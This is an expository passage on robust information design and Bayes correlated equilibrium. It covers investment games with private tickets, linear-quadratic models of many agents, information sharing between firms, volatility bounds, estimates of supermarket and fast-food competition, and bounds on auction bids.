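Suppose the government settles for investment in 40% of bad states, so p = 0.2. A public announcement wouldn't guarantee this. If the government announced "invest" in every good state and 40% of bad ones, both firms might invest after each announcement. But both might also stay out, because firm 1 would lose about 0.57 by investing alone, and firm 2 about 1.57.

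Numbered tickets produce the same pattern of investment without the bad equilibrium. In the other 60% of bad states, the government announces that the state is bad, and both firms stay out. Otherwise it gives each firm a private ticket:

1. It draws an order, with firm 1 first two times in three, and a starting number from 1, 2, 3 and so on, each slightly less likely than the one before.
2. The firm that comes first gets the starting number, and the other firm gets the next number up.
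3. In a small fraction of good states, both firms get ticket 1 instead. The government makes this much more likely than drawing 1 as the starting number.

A firm with ticket 1 is almost certain that the state is good, so it invests whatever the other firm does. A firm with ticket 2 doesn't know whether the other has ticket 1 or ticket 3. Even if it expects the other to invest only with ticket 1, its expected gain is about (½ × 3 − 0.2 × 6)/0.7 = 0.43, so it invests. A firm with ticket 3 can then count on a firm with ticket 2 to invest, and the same argument applies to each higher ticket in turn. Rubinstein's induction, which kept his two players from coordinating, here makes the firms coordinate. In the only equilibrium, an average of 1.4 firms invest.

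Morris and colleagues prove that this works in general for two-action games with strategic complements, provided there is a state in which the higher action (here, investing) is best for every player whatever the others do. To be the lowest equilibrium under some signals, an outcome must satisfy consistency, obedience and sequential obedience. These conditions are also sufficient if everyone sometimes takes the higher action in that state. The conditions are linear, so an analyst can still use linear programming to find the best guaranteed outcome.

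To see why sequential obedience is necessary, suppose that at first nobody invests, whatever their signals. The players then take turns, and each type switches to investing if it would strictly gain, given the switches so far. Because investments are complements, nobody wants to switch back, and the process leads to the equilibrium with the least investment. The order of the switches is the order that sequential obedience requires. Each type gained when it switched, so each player gains on average over all its types.

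The tickets work only if they stay private. Morris and colleagues show that a designer who also fears that players might share their messages in the most damaging way can do no better than a public signal. In this example, a public announcement guarantees investment only if firm 1 would invest alone. This requires ½ × 2 − 7p > 0, so the government can count on investment in up to two sevenths of bad states.

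| What the government assumes | Upper limit on the average number of investors |
|---|---|
| The firms play its favourite equilibrium | 1.9 |
| They play the worst equilibrium but keep messages private | 1.5 |
| They play the worst equilibrium and may share messages | 1.29 |

Firm 1 sometimes invests alone in the 1.9 outcome, but never in the best guaranteed outcome. This is surprising because the firms have different costs, but investing together costs less per investor in the bad state (6 instead of 7 or 8). Morris and colleagues prove that complete coordination is optimal under adversarial selection in any game of this kind that has a potential, if the players aren't too different and the designer doesn't favour partial participation. The designer then has everyone act in all the states where the potential is higher when everyone acts than when nobody does, and adds other states until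 the average advantage has fallen to zero.

The guarantee depends on long chains of reasoning, and real players who can follow only a few steps might not invest. The number of tickets needed is finite in each case but has no upper bound across cases. In games with more than two actions, a version of sequential obedience is still necessary, but nobody knows whether it is sufficient in general.

### Many agents

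Farhadi and Chli (2026), in *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities*, apply sequential obedience to larger groups. In their model, an agent who cooperates gains

b − c + λ × (the share of the others who cooperate),

where b is the private benefit, c is the cost, and λ measures how much agents benefit from each other's cooperation. All three are the same for every agent, although b and λ can depend on the state.

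If everyone cooperates, the obedience condition includes the full λ. Sequential obedience includes only λ/2, because in a random order an average of half the others come before any given agent. Suppose b − c is −3 and λ is 5 in the only state the agents think possible. Each agent gains 2 if all cooperate, so universal cooperation is an equilibrium. But the designer can't guarantee it, because b − c + λ/2 is −0.5. If the agents think another state with a higher b or λ is possible, the designer can try to offset this shortfall by not telling them which state holds.

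The designer can therefore give each state a score, sort the states by score, and recommend cooperation above a threshold, with a lottery for at most one state at the boundary. Farhadi and Chli tried this on models of vaccination and technology adoption. Designs that relied on obedience alone had higher predicted welfare in both models, but only because they assumed that the agents would play the best equilibrium. The opposite assumption, that agents cooperate only when they expect to gain from it even under pessimistic beliefs, is also part of the model, and Farhadi and Chli did not observe this behaviour in real agents.

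### Other ways to choose among equilibria

The worst equilibrium is plausible when the low action is the status quo and players leave it only if staying would be irrational. It isn't always the most likely one, though, because people who have coordinated successfully for years may well continue to do so.

Sometimes assuming the worst equilibrium also gives a useless answer. Bergemann and Morris mention a problem studied by Gabriel Carroll, in which a buyer and a seller may trade and the analyst wants to know how badly poor information could hurt them. Never trading is always an equilibrium, whatever the two know, so Carroll looks for the information that does the most damage even when they play their best equilibrium.

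*On Information Design in Games*, by Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, presents a method that works with any of these assumptions. It uses the players' beliefs instead of recommendations. The first step is to determine which combinations of beliefs and higher-order beliefs a designer can create. A *selection rule* then specifies which outcome follows when several are possible, and the designer chooses the most valuable distribution of beliefs. To switch from the best equilibrium to the worst, the analyst changes only the selection rule.

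For a single player, this is the method that gave the prosecutor a 60% conviction rate. We can graph the chance of conviction against the judge's belief in the defendant's guilt. By mixing different kinds of evidence, the prosecutor can reach any average of points on the graph, as long as the beliefs average to the prior. The *concave envelope* is the highest curve the prosecutor can reach this way. Mathevet and colleagues show that a similar construction works for several players, with the players' beliefs about each other replacing the judge's single probability of guilt.

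They use it to solve a symmetric version of the two-firm investment game above under adversarial selection. Their solution uses far fewer signals than the general ticket construction would, so the players need fewer steps of reasoning, at least in that game.

### Excluded outcomes and assured outcomes

Suppose a regulator is mainly worried that both firms will invest in the bad state. Firm 2's obedience condition limits how often this can happen. Investing earns firm 2 at most ½ × 4 = 2 on average from good states, and it loses 5 whenever both firms invest in a bad one. The probability that the state is bad and both firms invest is therefore at most 0.4, so both invest in at most 80% of bad states.

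This limit holds whichever equilibrium the players settle on, because the set of BCEs includes the outcomes of the worst equilibria as well as the best. The regulator can rule out a harmful outcome that lies outside the set, as long as the other assumptions behind BCE hold.

The regulator cannot guarantee a good outcome just because it is in the set of BCE. In one BCE both firms invest in every good state, but in another neither firm ever invests. To guarantee the good outcome, the regulator would have to know which signals the firms receive and check every equilibrium that those signals allow.

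Even the ticket scheme's guarantee fails if the firms have another source of information. If both also learn the state from a newspaper, they invest only when the state is good, and the average number of investors falls from 1.4 to 1. The 80% limit on joint investment in bad states still holds, because it was calculated to cover extra information of this kind.

The same distinction applies to claims about the safety of AI agents. A developer who shows that safe cooperation is a BCE has shown that it is possible. If the agents then cooperate in a test, the developer has seen one equilibrium given the information they had in the test. After release, the agents might settle on another equilibrium even if they receive the same signals, unless something steers them towards the safe one while they learn.

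A developer can make a stronger claim by finding the *lowest* probability of the good outcome in any BCE. That minimum is often zero if the developer knows nothing about the agents' information, but it can be higher if the developer knows some of their signals, as it was for the firm with accurate market research.

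## Many agents who respond to the average of the others

An analyst who didn't know the investing firm's information could say only that it would invest between 0% and 77.5% of the time. Bergemann and Morris also study a large population in which the average action is the same whatever the agents know. There is also no danger of ending up in a bad equilibrium, because the signals usually assumed in this model, one private and one public, lead to exactly one equilibrium.

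### The model

Each agent chooses a number. The best choice for agent i is

aᵢ = r Eᵢ[A] + s Eᵢ[θ] + k,

where A is the average action in the population, θ is the payoff state, and Eᵢ is what agent i expects given its information. Actions are strategic complements if r is positive, so that agents want to move with the average, and substitutes if r is negative. The model requires r to be below 1, since otherwise each agent's reaction to the others would feed on itself. The number s measures how much agents care about the state, and k is a constant.

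This rule fits many small firms that sell the same product. Suppose the price is sθ + rA + k, where θ is the strength of demand, A is average output, and r is negative because more output lowers the price. An output of a costs ½a² in total, so the last unit costs a. A firm too small to affect the price expands until that last unit's cost equals the price it expects, which gives the rule above.

It also fits a guessing game that Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin studied in 2002. Each player loses points for guessing far from the truth θ and far from the average guess A. If the first penalty has weight 1 − r and the second has weight r, player i's best guess is r Eᵢ[A] + (1 − r) Eᵢ[θ].

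### Why the average stays the same

Let μ be the prior mean of the state and m the mean action. An agent may expect too high a state on one day and too low a state on another, but with a common prior these errors cancel out, so the mean of Eᵢ[θ] is μ. For the same reason, the mean of Eᵢ[A] is m. Taking the mean of both sides of the rule gives m = rm + sμ + k, and therefore

m = (sμ + k)/(1 − r).

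This formula doesn't depend on what the agents know. If r = 0.5, s = 1, k = 0 and the mean state is 2, the mean action is 4. Agents who know nothing about the state always choose 4, while agents who know it choose 2θ, which is 4 on average.

Only the mean across all states is fixed. When θ happens to be 3, uninformed agents still choose 4 but informed ones choose 6.

The result depends on the rule being linear. Equal changes in expectations then always have equal effects, so good and bad news cancel out. In contrast, a rise in confidence from 40% to 60% had no effect on the investing firm's decision, but a rise from 60% to 70% changed it. The result also depends on the common prior. If all the agents wrongly believed that the mean state was 3, and knew that the others believed it, their mean action would be 6.

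Miyashita (2024), in *Identification of Information Structures in Bayesian Games*, lets agents differ, with each responding to its own weighted average of the others' actions. The weights can be positive or negative. Every agent's mean action still depends only on the payoffs and the mean state, even if the state and the signals are not normally distributed.

### Two correlations describe everything else

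Information does affect how much actions vary. Subtract the means from both sides of the rule, multiply by aᵢ − m, and average again. The result is

Var(a) = r Cov(a, A) + s Cov(a, θ),

which is obedience in another form. An agent's action can vary only as far as it helps the agent to follow the average or the state.

Bergemann and Morris concentrate on BCEs in which all agents behave alike and the actions and the state are jointly normal. Two correlations are then enough to describe the whole outcome. Let c be the correlation between two agents' actions, and d the correlation between an agent's action and the state. With σ for standard deviations, the equation above becomes

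σₐ = s d σ_θ/(1 − rc).

There are only two other conditions. First, d must have the same sign as s. Second, c must be at least d², because agents who all follow the state also follow each other. If each action has a correlation of 0.8 with the state and the agents have nothing else in common, two agents' actions have a correlation of 0.64. Shared noise can raise this figure, but nothing can lower it in a large population. (In small groups c can even be negative. With three agents, it can be as low as −0.5.)

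In the numerical example, the state and the noise in each signal both have a standard deviation of 1. The table compares four kinds of information.

| What each agent learns | c | d | Standard deviation of one agent's action | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| A private signal | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| A public signal | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
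| The state | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The private and public signals are equally informative about the state, but the public one makes the average action vary twice as much. Agents also learn from the public signal what the others have observed, and because r is positive, they respond to that as well.

Every pair of correlations that satisfies the two conditions (apart from extreme cases such as the ones in the table, where a signal is missing or perfect) comes from exactly one combination of a noisy private signal and a noisy public one. With N = 1 − rc − (1 − r)d², the standard deviations of the noise are

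private: N σ_θ/(|d| √(1 − c)), and public: N σ_θ/((1 − r) |d| √(c − d²)).

If c and d are both 0.8, then N is 0.28, and the standard deviation is 0.78 for the private noise and 1.75 for the public noise. Agents with these signals choose actions with a standard deviation of 0.8/(1 − 0.4), or 1.33.

An analyst who knows only the payoffs and the prior can therefore say that the mean action is 4 and that its standard deviation is between 0 and 2. The differences between agents are also limited. The variance of actions around the average is (1 − c)σₐ², which is highest when c = d² = 1/(2 − r), or two thirds in this example. The standard deviation around the average is then 0.71. Agents act alike when they know very little or when they know the state, so they differ most when they have private signals of moderate quality.

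### When the analyst knows some of the signals

Suppose the analyst knows that the agents have a certain private or public signal, and that they may have more information. Any BCE matches one pair of signals, so the analyst can keep the pairs (c, d) that require signals at least as accurate as the known ones and discard the rest. With the same numbers as before, this leaves:

| Known signal (noise of 1) | Lowest c | Lowest d | Standard deviation of one agent's action |
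|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| Private | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.94 to 2 |
| Public | 0.91 | 0.71 | 1.41 to 2 |

A known public signal narrows the prediction more here, because agents who want to match each other have a strong reason to use it. Extra private information could lower the correlation between their actions, but not below 0.91.

In this model, even a very noisy known signal rules out some behaviour, because agents adjust their actions a little in response to any news. In the investing firm example, market research had to be right about 65% of the time before it ruled out any behaviour.

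### Should competing firms share what they know?

Firms that are unsure about demand could pool their market research through a trade association. Clarke (1983), in *Collusion and the incentives for information sharing*, found that pooling never benefits every one of them if they keep competing. In his model, the demand curve is a straight line, each firm's cost per unit is constant, and each firm has its own noisy estimate of demand.

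If demand and the noise in each of two firms' estimates of it both have a variance of 1, and each extra unit lowers the price by 1, each firm earns 0.080 on average by responding to its own estimate. If the firms pool their estimates, each earns 0.074. The pooled estimate is more accurate, but it leads both firms to expand at the same time, which pushes the price down.

Clarke therefore suggested that authorities could treat information pooling as evidence of collusion. He regretted this, because society does best when firms share information and still compete.

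Economists later found exceptions. Li (1985, *Cournot Oligopoly with Information Sharing*) confirmed that firms don't share information about an unknown that affects them all, but found that they reveal everything if each is uncertain about something specific to itself. Others showed that full sharing can also be profitable when the cost of each extra unit rises steeply enough.

All these studies assumed that the association would send the same report to every firm. Bergemann and Morris drop this assumption. In their model, a firm's output equals the price it expects, so its expected profit is half the mean of its squared output. Mean output is fixed, which means that firms earn more when their output varies more. They therefore want

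σₐ² = s² σ_θ² d²/(1 − rc)²

to be as large as possible. Since r is negative, they want a high correlation with demand and a low correlation with each other. The best they can do is to have no shared noise, so that c = d². If r is between −1 and 0, they should then learn demand exactly. If r is below −1, the best value of c is −1/r.

Suppose r = −3, s = 1, demand has a variance of 1, and each firm's own estimate has a noise variance of 4. The association can work out demand exactly, because errors cancel out across a large number of firms. It has three main options:

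| What the association sends | c | Average profit from responding to demand |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.039 |
| The exact state of demand | 1 | 0.031 |
| A separate noisy report to each firm | 0.33 | 0.042 |

If the association could share only everything or nothing, the firms would prefer nothing, as in Clarke's model. They do better still if it gives each firm a second estimate, as noisy as the firm's own, with errors that differ across firms. If the firms' own estimates had a noise variance below 2, their outputs would already be too closely correlated, and they would want no report.

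A trade association is therefore weaker evidence of collusion than Clarke thought, because competing firms can also have reasons to join one. Whether they do depends on how sensitive the price is to output and whether members get identical reports.

Miyashita and Ui (2023), in *LQG Information Design*, find a similar pattern when agents respond only to their neighbours in a network. If the state is the same for everyone and actions are strong enough substitutes, the signals that maximise the agents' total payoff are private and noisy. The signals combined would reveal the state, but no single agent learns it. They also prove that a designer with a quadratic objective and a normally distributed state loses nothing by using only normally distributed signals.

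### How volatile can the average be?

With a common state and positive r, the average action varies most when everybody knows the state. This changes if agents also have shocks of their own. In *Information and Volatility*, Bergemann, Heumann and Morris look for the information that makes the average vary most.

Let agent i's payoff state be θ + νᵢ, where νᵢ is a shock that affects only that agent. The values r = 0.5 and s = 1 stay the same, θ has a standard deviation of 1, and each νᵢ has a standard deviation of 4. If agents know both θ and their own νᵢ, the individual shocks cancel out in the average action, which still moves by 2 for every unit of θ.

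Now suppose each agent sees only the combined number

zᵢ = 8(θ − μ) + νᵢ.

The signal zᵢ has no noise, but the agent can't separate the part due to θ from the part due to its own shock. Its best estimates are that θ is 0.1zᵢ above its mean and that its own shock is 0.2zᵢ. If the others raise their actions by half of their own z, the average action rises by 4 for every unit of θ, so the agent expects the average to be 0.4zᵢ above its mean. Its best response is to raise its own action by 0.5 × 0.4zᵢ + 0.1zᵢ + 0.2zᵢ = 0.5zᵢ. The others follow the same rule, so this is an equilibrium.

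The standard deviation of the average is now 4, twice what it was when agents knew everything. When θ rises by 1, every zᵢ rises by 8, and each agent concludes on average that the common state is up by 0.8 and its own shock is 1.6. All the agents mistake part of the common rise for their own shocks, so they overreact together. Robert Lucas used this kind of confusion in 1972 to explain economy-wide swings.

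No other information can make the average vary more. The highest possible standard deviation follows from the variance equation and the limits on the correlations:

|s| [σ_θ + √(σ_θ² + (1 − r)σ_ν²)]/(2(1 − r)).

Total output can become arbitrarily volatile as individual shocks grow, even though these shocks cancel out across the population. An economist who sees large swings in total output therefore can't conclude that there were large common shocks without knowing something about what firms could observe. *Macro-financial volatility under dispersed information* (Miao, Wu and Young, 2021) finds the same for share prices in a model of financial markets.

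### Working backwards from behaviour

So far the analyst has known r, s and k and predicted behaviour. Often the analyst has a record of actions and states and wants to learn the payoffs instead. Suppose the record is long enough to give the means, the standard deviations and both correlations exactly. The model then provides two equations:

s = σₐ(1 − rc)/(d σ_θ) and k = (1 − r)m − sμ.

There are three unknowns, so the analyst can choose any r below 1 and find matching values of s and k. The formulas for the noise then give signals that would produce the same record.

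For example, suppose the mean action is 4, its standard deviation is 1.33, and both correlations are 0.8. The state has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, as before. Here are three of the many explanations:

| r | s | k | Noise in the private signal | Noise in the public signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (agents want to match) | 1 | 0 | 0.78 | 1.75 |
| 0 (agents ignore each other) | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.01 | 1.13 |
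| −1 (agents want to differ) | 3 | 2 | 1.45 | 0.81 |

All three give exactly the same joint distribution of actions and states, so more data of this kind would never distinguish them. Agents may act alike because they want to match each other, or because they care a great deal about the state and get most of their information from the same source, even though they would rather differ.

The difference matters once something changes. For example, if everyone learned the state, a one-unit increase in θ would move actions by 2 in the first case, 1.67 in the second and 1.5 in the third.

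The analyst can still recover the sign of s, which is the same as the sign of d, and so can tell whether agents want to act higher or lower when the state is high. The record also bounds s/(1 − r), the response of fully informed agents to the state. When d is positive, this response must be greater than cσₐ/(d σ_θ), which is 1.33 here.

If the analyst knew how accurate the public and private signals were, and both were informative but imperfect, they could work out r from the weights that agents put on them. Agents who want to match the others give extra weight to the public signal, and agents who want to differ give it less.

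Knowing the minimum accuracy of the agents' information can be enough to find the sign of r. Suppose the analyst in this example learns that the public signal has a noise of at most 1. Then r must be −0.25 or lower, by the formula for public noise. Agents with such good shared information would act more alike than they do here unless they were trying to differ. If the analyst learns instead that the private noise is at most 0.9, r must be at least 0.24, so the agents want to match.

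Miyashita asks what can be inferred from the same record about the agents' information. An agent's action can't reflect more about the state than the agent knows. The agent's information therefore removes at least d² of the state's variance, which is 64% here, whatever the payoffs are. In the three explanations above, the true shares are 66.2%, 64% and 66.5%. The share equals this minimum when r is zero, because actions then depend only on what agents believe about the state. Otherwise agents also respond to what they expect from others, so their actions may leave out some of what they know about the state or include something besides it.

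This minimum can help to predict the effects of a new policy. In Miyashita's example, a tax authority observes firms' outputs under one tax rate and considers another. The firms' information stays the same, so the minimum still applies. If τ is the new rate, demand has a variance of 1 and the price falls by 1 for each extra unit of average output, the firms' responses to demand bring in expected revenue of at least

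τ(1 − τ)/(2 − τ)² × the minimum share.

With a share of 64% and a tax of 50%, this is about 0.07. The authority can guarantee this amount without knowing the firms' signals, but it must know how the tax enters their profits.

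## Recovering payoffs from behaviour: supermarkets and auctions

Most of the examples so far started with known payoffs. An economist studying a real market usually has to estimate payoffs from what firms do, so a wrong assumption about the firms' information can distort the estimates as well as the predictions. In the model with many agents, the same record of behaviour was consistent with agents who want to match each other and with agents who want to differ. Field data can narrow down the payoffs further when the analyst observes many markets that differ in known ways, such as size.

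### Mistaking ignorance for weak competition

*Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information* (Magnolfi and Roncoroni, 2020) gives a simple example in which two firms each decide whether to enter a market. Firm i earns εᵢ if it enters alone, εᵢ + Δ if its rival enters too, and nothing if it stays out. The term εᵢ stands for the part of the firm's profitability that the economist can't see, such as local building costs. It is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, independently of the rival's. The economist wants to estimate Δ, the effect of a rival's entry on a firm's profit.

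Suppose the true value of Δ is −0.5 and each firm knows only its own ε. In equilibrium, each firm enters if its ε is above 0.2, which happens 40% of the time. The threshold is 0.2 because an entering firm expects to lose 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to competition. Both firms enter in 16% of markets.

Now suppose the economist wrongly assumes that the firms know each other's ε. Then both enter only if each can make a profit despite the other, which has probability ((1 + Δ)/2)². This equals 16% if Δ is −0.2. The economist would conclude that competition does less than half the harm it really does, because they would mistake firms that entered without expecting a rival for firms that could profit despite one.

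With BCE, the economist instead looks for every value of Δ that fits the data under *some* information. A value of −0.1 doesn't fit, because any firm with an ε above 0.1 would then enter whatever it believed about its rival. That would be 45% of firms, but only 40% enter. Magnolfi and Roncoroni use all the obedience conditions and the frequencies of all four outcomes to find that Δ must be −0.33 or lower. The remaining values form the *identified set*, which contains every parameter value consistent with the data and the model's assumptions. Here it extends to −1, the strongest effect they considered.

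The general procedure tests one candidate set of parameters at a time. Let ν(y, ε) be the probability that the firms make the entry decisions y and have the unobserved profitabilities ε. A candidate belongs to the identified set if some ν is a BCE for those parameters, with each firm knowing its own ε, and matches the observed frequency of each combination of entry decisions. Both requirements are linear in ν, so a computer can check each candidate quickly. By the equivalence theorem, a candidate passes exactly when the data could have come from equilibrium behaviour under some information. Both the information and the equilibrium may differ from market to market.

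Differences between markets can narrow the identified set considerably. If one firm almost never enters a market because it is unattractive, the other firm's decisions there reveal what it earns alone, and if one firm almost always enters, the other's decisions reveal what it earns with a rival. In a simulation with a true rival effect of −1, Magnolfi and Roncoroni could narrow the effect only to between −2.19 and −0.82 when the markets were fairly similar, but to between −1.06 and −0.88 when the characteristics that matter to only one firm varied three times as much.

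### Supermarkets and malls in Italy

Magnolfi and Roncoroni use this method to study whether large malls drive out local supermarkets in Italy. A mall usually contains a big grocery store, which may take customers from other supermarkets, but its other shops may bring more shoppers to the area.

The data cover 484 local markets in northern and central Italy at the end of 2013, of which 63 had a large mall. Three kinds of supermarket group compete: cooperatives, independent Italian groups, and the French multinationals Carrefour and Auchan. The model treats each kind as one player, and each player either has at least one large supermarket in a market or has none. A player's profit depends on the size of the market, whether the market is in its home region, whether there is a large mall, which of the other two players are present, and its own ε.

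The model assumes that each player knows at least its own ε, the probabilities of the others' ε, and everything about the market that the economist can observe. Leaving open what else a player knows suits this industry. Local authorities sometimes require a new store to pay for roads or car parks, and they negotiate these costs privately, so it is hard to say how much the other groups find out.

The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the main effects, measured in standard deviations of ε. The complete-information model assumes that all three players know each other's ε.

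| | BCE | Complete information |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect on the other players of:** | | |
| Cooperatives | −5.30 to −1.11 | −2.40 to −0.73 |
| Italian groups | −6.11 to −1.69 | −2.45 to −1.34 |
| French groups | −7.12 to −1.55 | −3.46 to −0.39 |
| **Effect of a large mall on:** | | |
| Cooperatives | −3.26 to 1.79 | −2.37 to 0.45 |
| Italian groups | −3.77 to 1.49 | −2.63 to −0.53 |
| French groups | −2.94 to 1.02 | −4.39 to −0.19 |

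Under both models, supermarket groups reduce each other's profits, but the effects can be much larger under BCE. The same happened in the two-firm example, where assuming that firms could foresee their rivals' decisions made competition look milder than it was. Malls harm the Italian and French groups under complete information, but under BCE they could help or harm any of the three groups.

If the complete-information model were correct and the data unlimited, its estimates would lie inside the BCE intervals. Some lie outside, such as the −4.39 for the effect of malls on French groups. This could be due to chance, or the model could be wrong. The opposite assumption, that each player knows only its own ε, gives stranger results. In that version, which also requires the players' ε to be independent, a French group's presence *raises* its rivals' profits by between 1.73 and 3.51.

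The BCE estimates depend on treating the location of malls as given. If developers choose places that are good or bad for supermarkets in ways the data don't show, the estimated effect of malls will be wrong under any assumption about the players' information. Magnolfi and Roncoroni defend treating mall locations as given by pointing out that malls draw shoppers from a much wider area than supermarkets do, and that developers often have to build wherever they can find enough land.

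### What would happen without the malls?

Eight small markets in the data had a large mall but no supermarket of the kind studied. Magnolfi and Roncoroni calculate what might have happened if regulation had kept the malls out. For each outcome, they find the highest probability in any equilibrium, with and without the mall, and average the change over the eight markets. They use the highest probability because a regulator who wants more competition might also help firms reach a favourable equilibrium.

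| Change in the highest probability that: | BCE | Complete information |
|---|---|---|
| At least two players enter | −42 to +24 points | +7 to +40 points |
| No player enters | −24 to +27 points | −56 to +4 points |

In the complete-information model, removing malls makes room for competing supermarkets at every parameter value that fits the data, which is a good argument for restricting malls. The results under BCE do not support this conclusion. The argument therefore depends on assuming that supermarket groups know each other's costs, and there is little evidence that they do. Grieco's *Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures* (2014), an earlier study of grocery stores, also found that restrictive assumptions about information can give misleading answers to such questions.

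### How low can winning bids be?

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris showed in 2017 how low the winning bids can be for a given distribution of values, whatever the bidders know.

For example, suppose two companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to both. Its value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If both companies know the value, competition pushes the price up to it, and the seller receives 0.5 on average. If neither knows more than the range of possible values, both bid 0.5. Other information can lead to much lower bids, but only down to a limit, because a company can profit by raising its bid when bids are too low.

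Suppose a company raises all its bids below some amount b to exactly b. This matters only when the winning bid would have been below b. If the company would have won anyway, it now pays more, and loses the difference between b and its old bid. If it would have lost, it now wins, and gains the value of the field minus b. In every such case, one company is in the first position and the other is in the second. Neither can gain on average from raising its bids, so adding the two companies' conditions gives

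2b ≥ average value + average winning bid,

where both averages cover only the cases in which the winning bid is below b.

Now suppose the winning bid is below b in a fraction q of auctions. The average value in those auctions is at least q/2, the average for the least valuable fraction q of fields. Bids can't be negative, so the inequality implies that b is at least q/4. This is true for every q, so the winning bids below b must average at least q/8. Putting that into the inequality raises the lower bound on b to 5q/16, and repeating the step brings the bound ever closer to q/3. At least half of winning bids must therefore be 1/6 or more, and the average winning bid must also be at least 1/6.

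The companies could have information that leads to exactly these bids. Suppose each company privately receives a number, and the true value of the field is the higher of the two. The numbers are independent, and each is below s with probability √s. In equilibrium, each company bids a third of its number.

A company with the number 0.25 bids 1/12 and wins half the time. When it wins, the field is worth 0.25, so its average profit is ½ × (0.25 − 1/12) = 1/12. If it bid 1/3, it would always win. The field would then be worth 5/12 on average, because the other company's number might be higher, and the average profit would again be 5/12 − 1/3 = 1/12. Any bid in between gives the same average profit, and a bid below 1/12 gives less.

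The seller's average revenue can therefore be as low as 1/6. It can't be more than 1/2, because the companies would then lose money on average.

### Working back from bids to values

In *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information*, Syrgkanis, Tamer and Ziani use bids to infer what the objects were worth. The oil example shows why bids alone may not determine this. Suppose an analyst has a long record of the bids just described but doesn't know the values. The companies might have had the information above, which would make the average field worth 1/2. But the true value might instead have been the lower of the two numbers, which would make the average only 1/6.

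The companies would bid exactly the same way in both cases. If the value is the lower number, a company with the number 0.25 still wins half the time with a bid of 1/12. The fields it wins are worth 1/12 on average, so it breaks even. It would also break even with any lower bid and lose money with any higher one.

These two explanations give the lowest and highest possible average values. The average value can't be below the average winning bid of 1/6, because the companies would then lose money. Setting b to 1/3, the highest bid, in the inequality above shows that the average value can't be more than 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2. So even with an unlimited record of these bids, we could conclude only that a field is worth, on average, between one and three times the average winning bid.

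Syrgkanis, Tamer and Ziani find such limits for any auction by linear programming. Let φ(a) be the observed frequency of the bids a, and x(v | a) the unknown probability that the value is v when the bids are a. If the bidders have no signals that the analyst knows of, obedience requires that

Σ φ(a) x(v | a) [uᵢ(a, v) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ, v)] ≥ 0

for every bidder i, every bid aᵢ and every alternative a′ᵢ, with the sum running over the other bids and the values. Only x is unknown. The supermarket study had to test one set of parameters at a time because the payoffs were unknown too. In an auction, the payoff is simply the value minus the bid for the winner and zero for everyone else. Two linear programs are therefore enough to find the lowest and highest possible average value.

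The method lets bidders have different information in different auctions, because any mixture of BCEs is also a BCE. It also makes better use of the data than the 2017 argument, which considers only one kind of deviation and doesn't use the observed distribution of bids. An analyst who has the bids can look for the deviation that would have been most tempting given those bids, which limits the possible values more tightly. In one example, Syrgkanis, Tamer and Ziani find that the bound from the 2017 argument is twice as large as the identified set. They apply their method to US offshore oil lease auctions.

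### Are the answers too wide?

A regulator learns little about the effect of malls from an estimate that removing them might change the chance of competition by anything from −42 to +24 percentage points. The width of that range does show that the data don't support a confident answer, but the regulator may reasonably want more than that.

More data would reduce the uncertainty only partly. Magnolfi and Roncoroni recalculated the possible outcomes for the eight markets using only the best-fitting parameter values, as if they had estimated the payoffs perfectly. The ranges narrowed by only about 30% on average, because many kinds of information and many equilibria were still possible.

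Weaker assumptions about behaviour would widen the range of possible answers. In a two-firm example, Magnolfi and Roncoroni replaced equilibrium with the requirement that each firm choose sensibly given some belief about a sensible rival. This put no limit on how harmful a rival might be. Narrowing the range therefore requires an extra assumption, and economists have tried several.

### When firms can see what their rivals did

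A restaurant chain can see which competitors have opened nearby. If it stays open for years, it is presumably content to be there given what it sees. Koh (2023), in *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games*, uses this idea to define *Bayes stable equilibrium*. The mediator now announces everyone's recommended action publicly, and each player must be willing to obey after hearing the whole announcement. For players with no known signals, the condition is that

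Σ ν(a, θ) [uᵢ(a, θ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0

for every player i, every combination of actions a and every alternative a′ᵢ. The sum runs only over the payoff states. The BCE condition also adds up over the other players' actions, so every Bayes stable equilibrium is a BCE, but many BCEs fail the new test.

The beach game shows the difference. Suppose Ana and Ben arrive early, see whether the other is there, and can still go home before the weather becomes clear. When both are there, each earns 1 if the day is hot and loses 3 if it is wet, so they are willing to stay only if a hot day is at least three times as likely as a wet one. Both vans can therefore be at the beach on at most a third of wet days, compared with two thirds in a BCE.

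Koh applies the concept to McDonald's and Burger King in about 55,000 urban neighbourhoods in the United States. The chains' decisions about where to operate are very persistent, as 95% of neighbourhoods with a McDonald's still have one three years later, and 92% of those with a Burger King do. The chains also have reason to learn from each other, since competitors are known to open next to McDonald's to benefit from its market research.

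The table shows confidence intervals for each chain's effect on the other's profit, again in standard deviations of unobserved profitability. The rows differ in the minimum information the chains are assumed to have.

| Each chain knows at least: | On McDonald's, stable | On McDonald's, BCE | On Burger King, stable | On Burger King, BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.83 to 1.62 | −4.83 to 1.92 | −1.81 to 1.22 | −3.84 to 3.33 |
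| McDonald's knows its own profitability | −0.89 to −0.14 | −4.85 to −0.17 | −1.19 to −0.25 | −3.98 to 0.72 |
| Both know their own profitability | No value fits | −4.85 to −2.11 | No value fits | −3.38 to −1.03 |

In the middle row, Bayes stable equilibrium shows that each chain harms the other and rules out the very large effects that BCE allows. If the analyst assumes nothing about the chains' information, neither method determines whether the chains harm or help each other. The analyst therefore still needs to know something about the players' other information, even when assuming that they can see each other's actions.

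The bottom row makes the same assumption Magnolfi and Roncoroni made about Italian supermarkets. Under Bayes stable equilibrium, no parameter values fit the American data. The reason may be that Burger King doesn't know how profitable a neighbourhood would be, or that the payoff model is wrong. BCE doesn't reject the assumption, because it lets chains keep restaurants they would close if they took their rival's presence into account.

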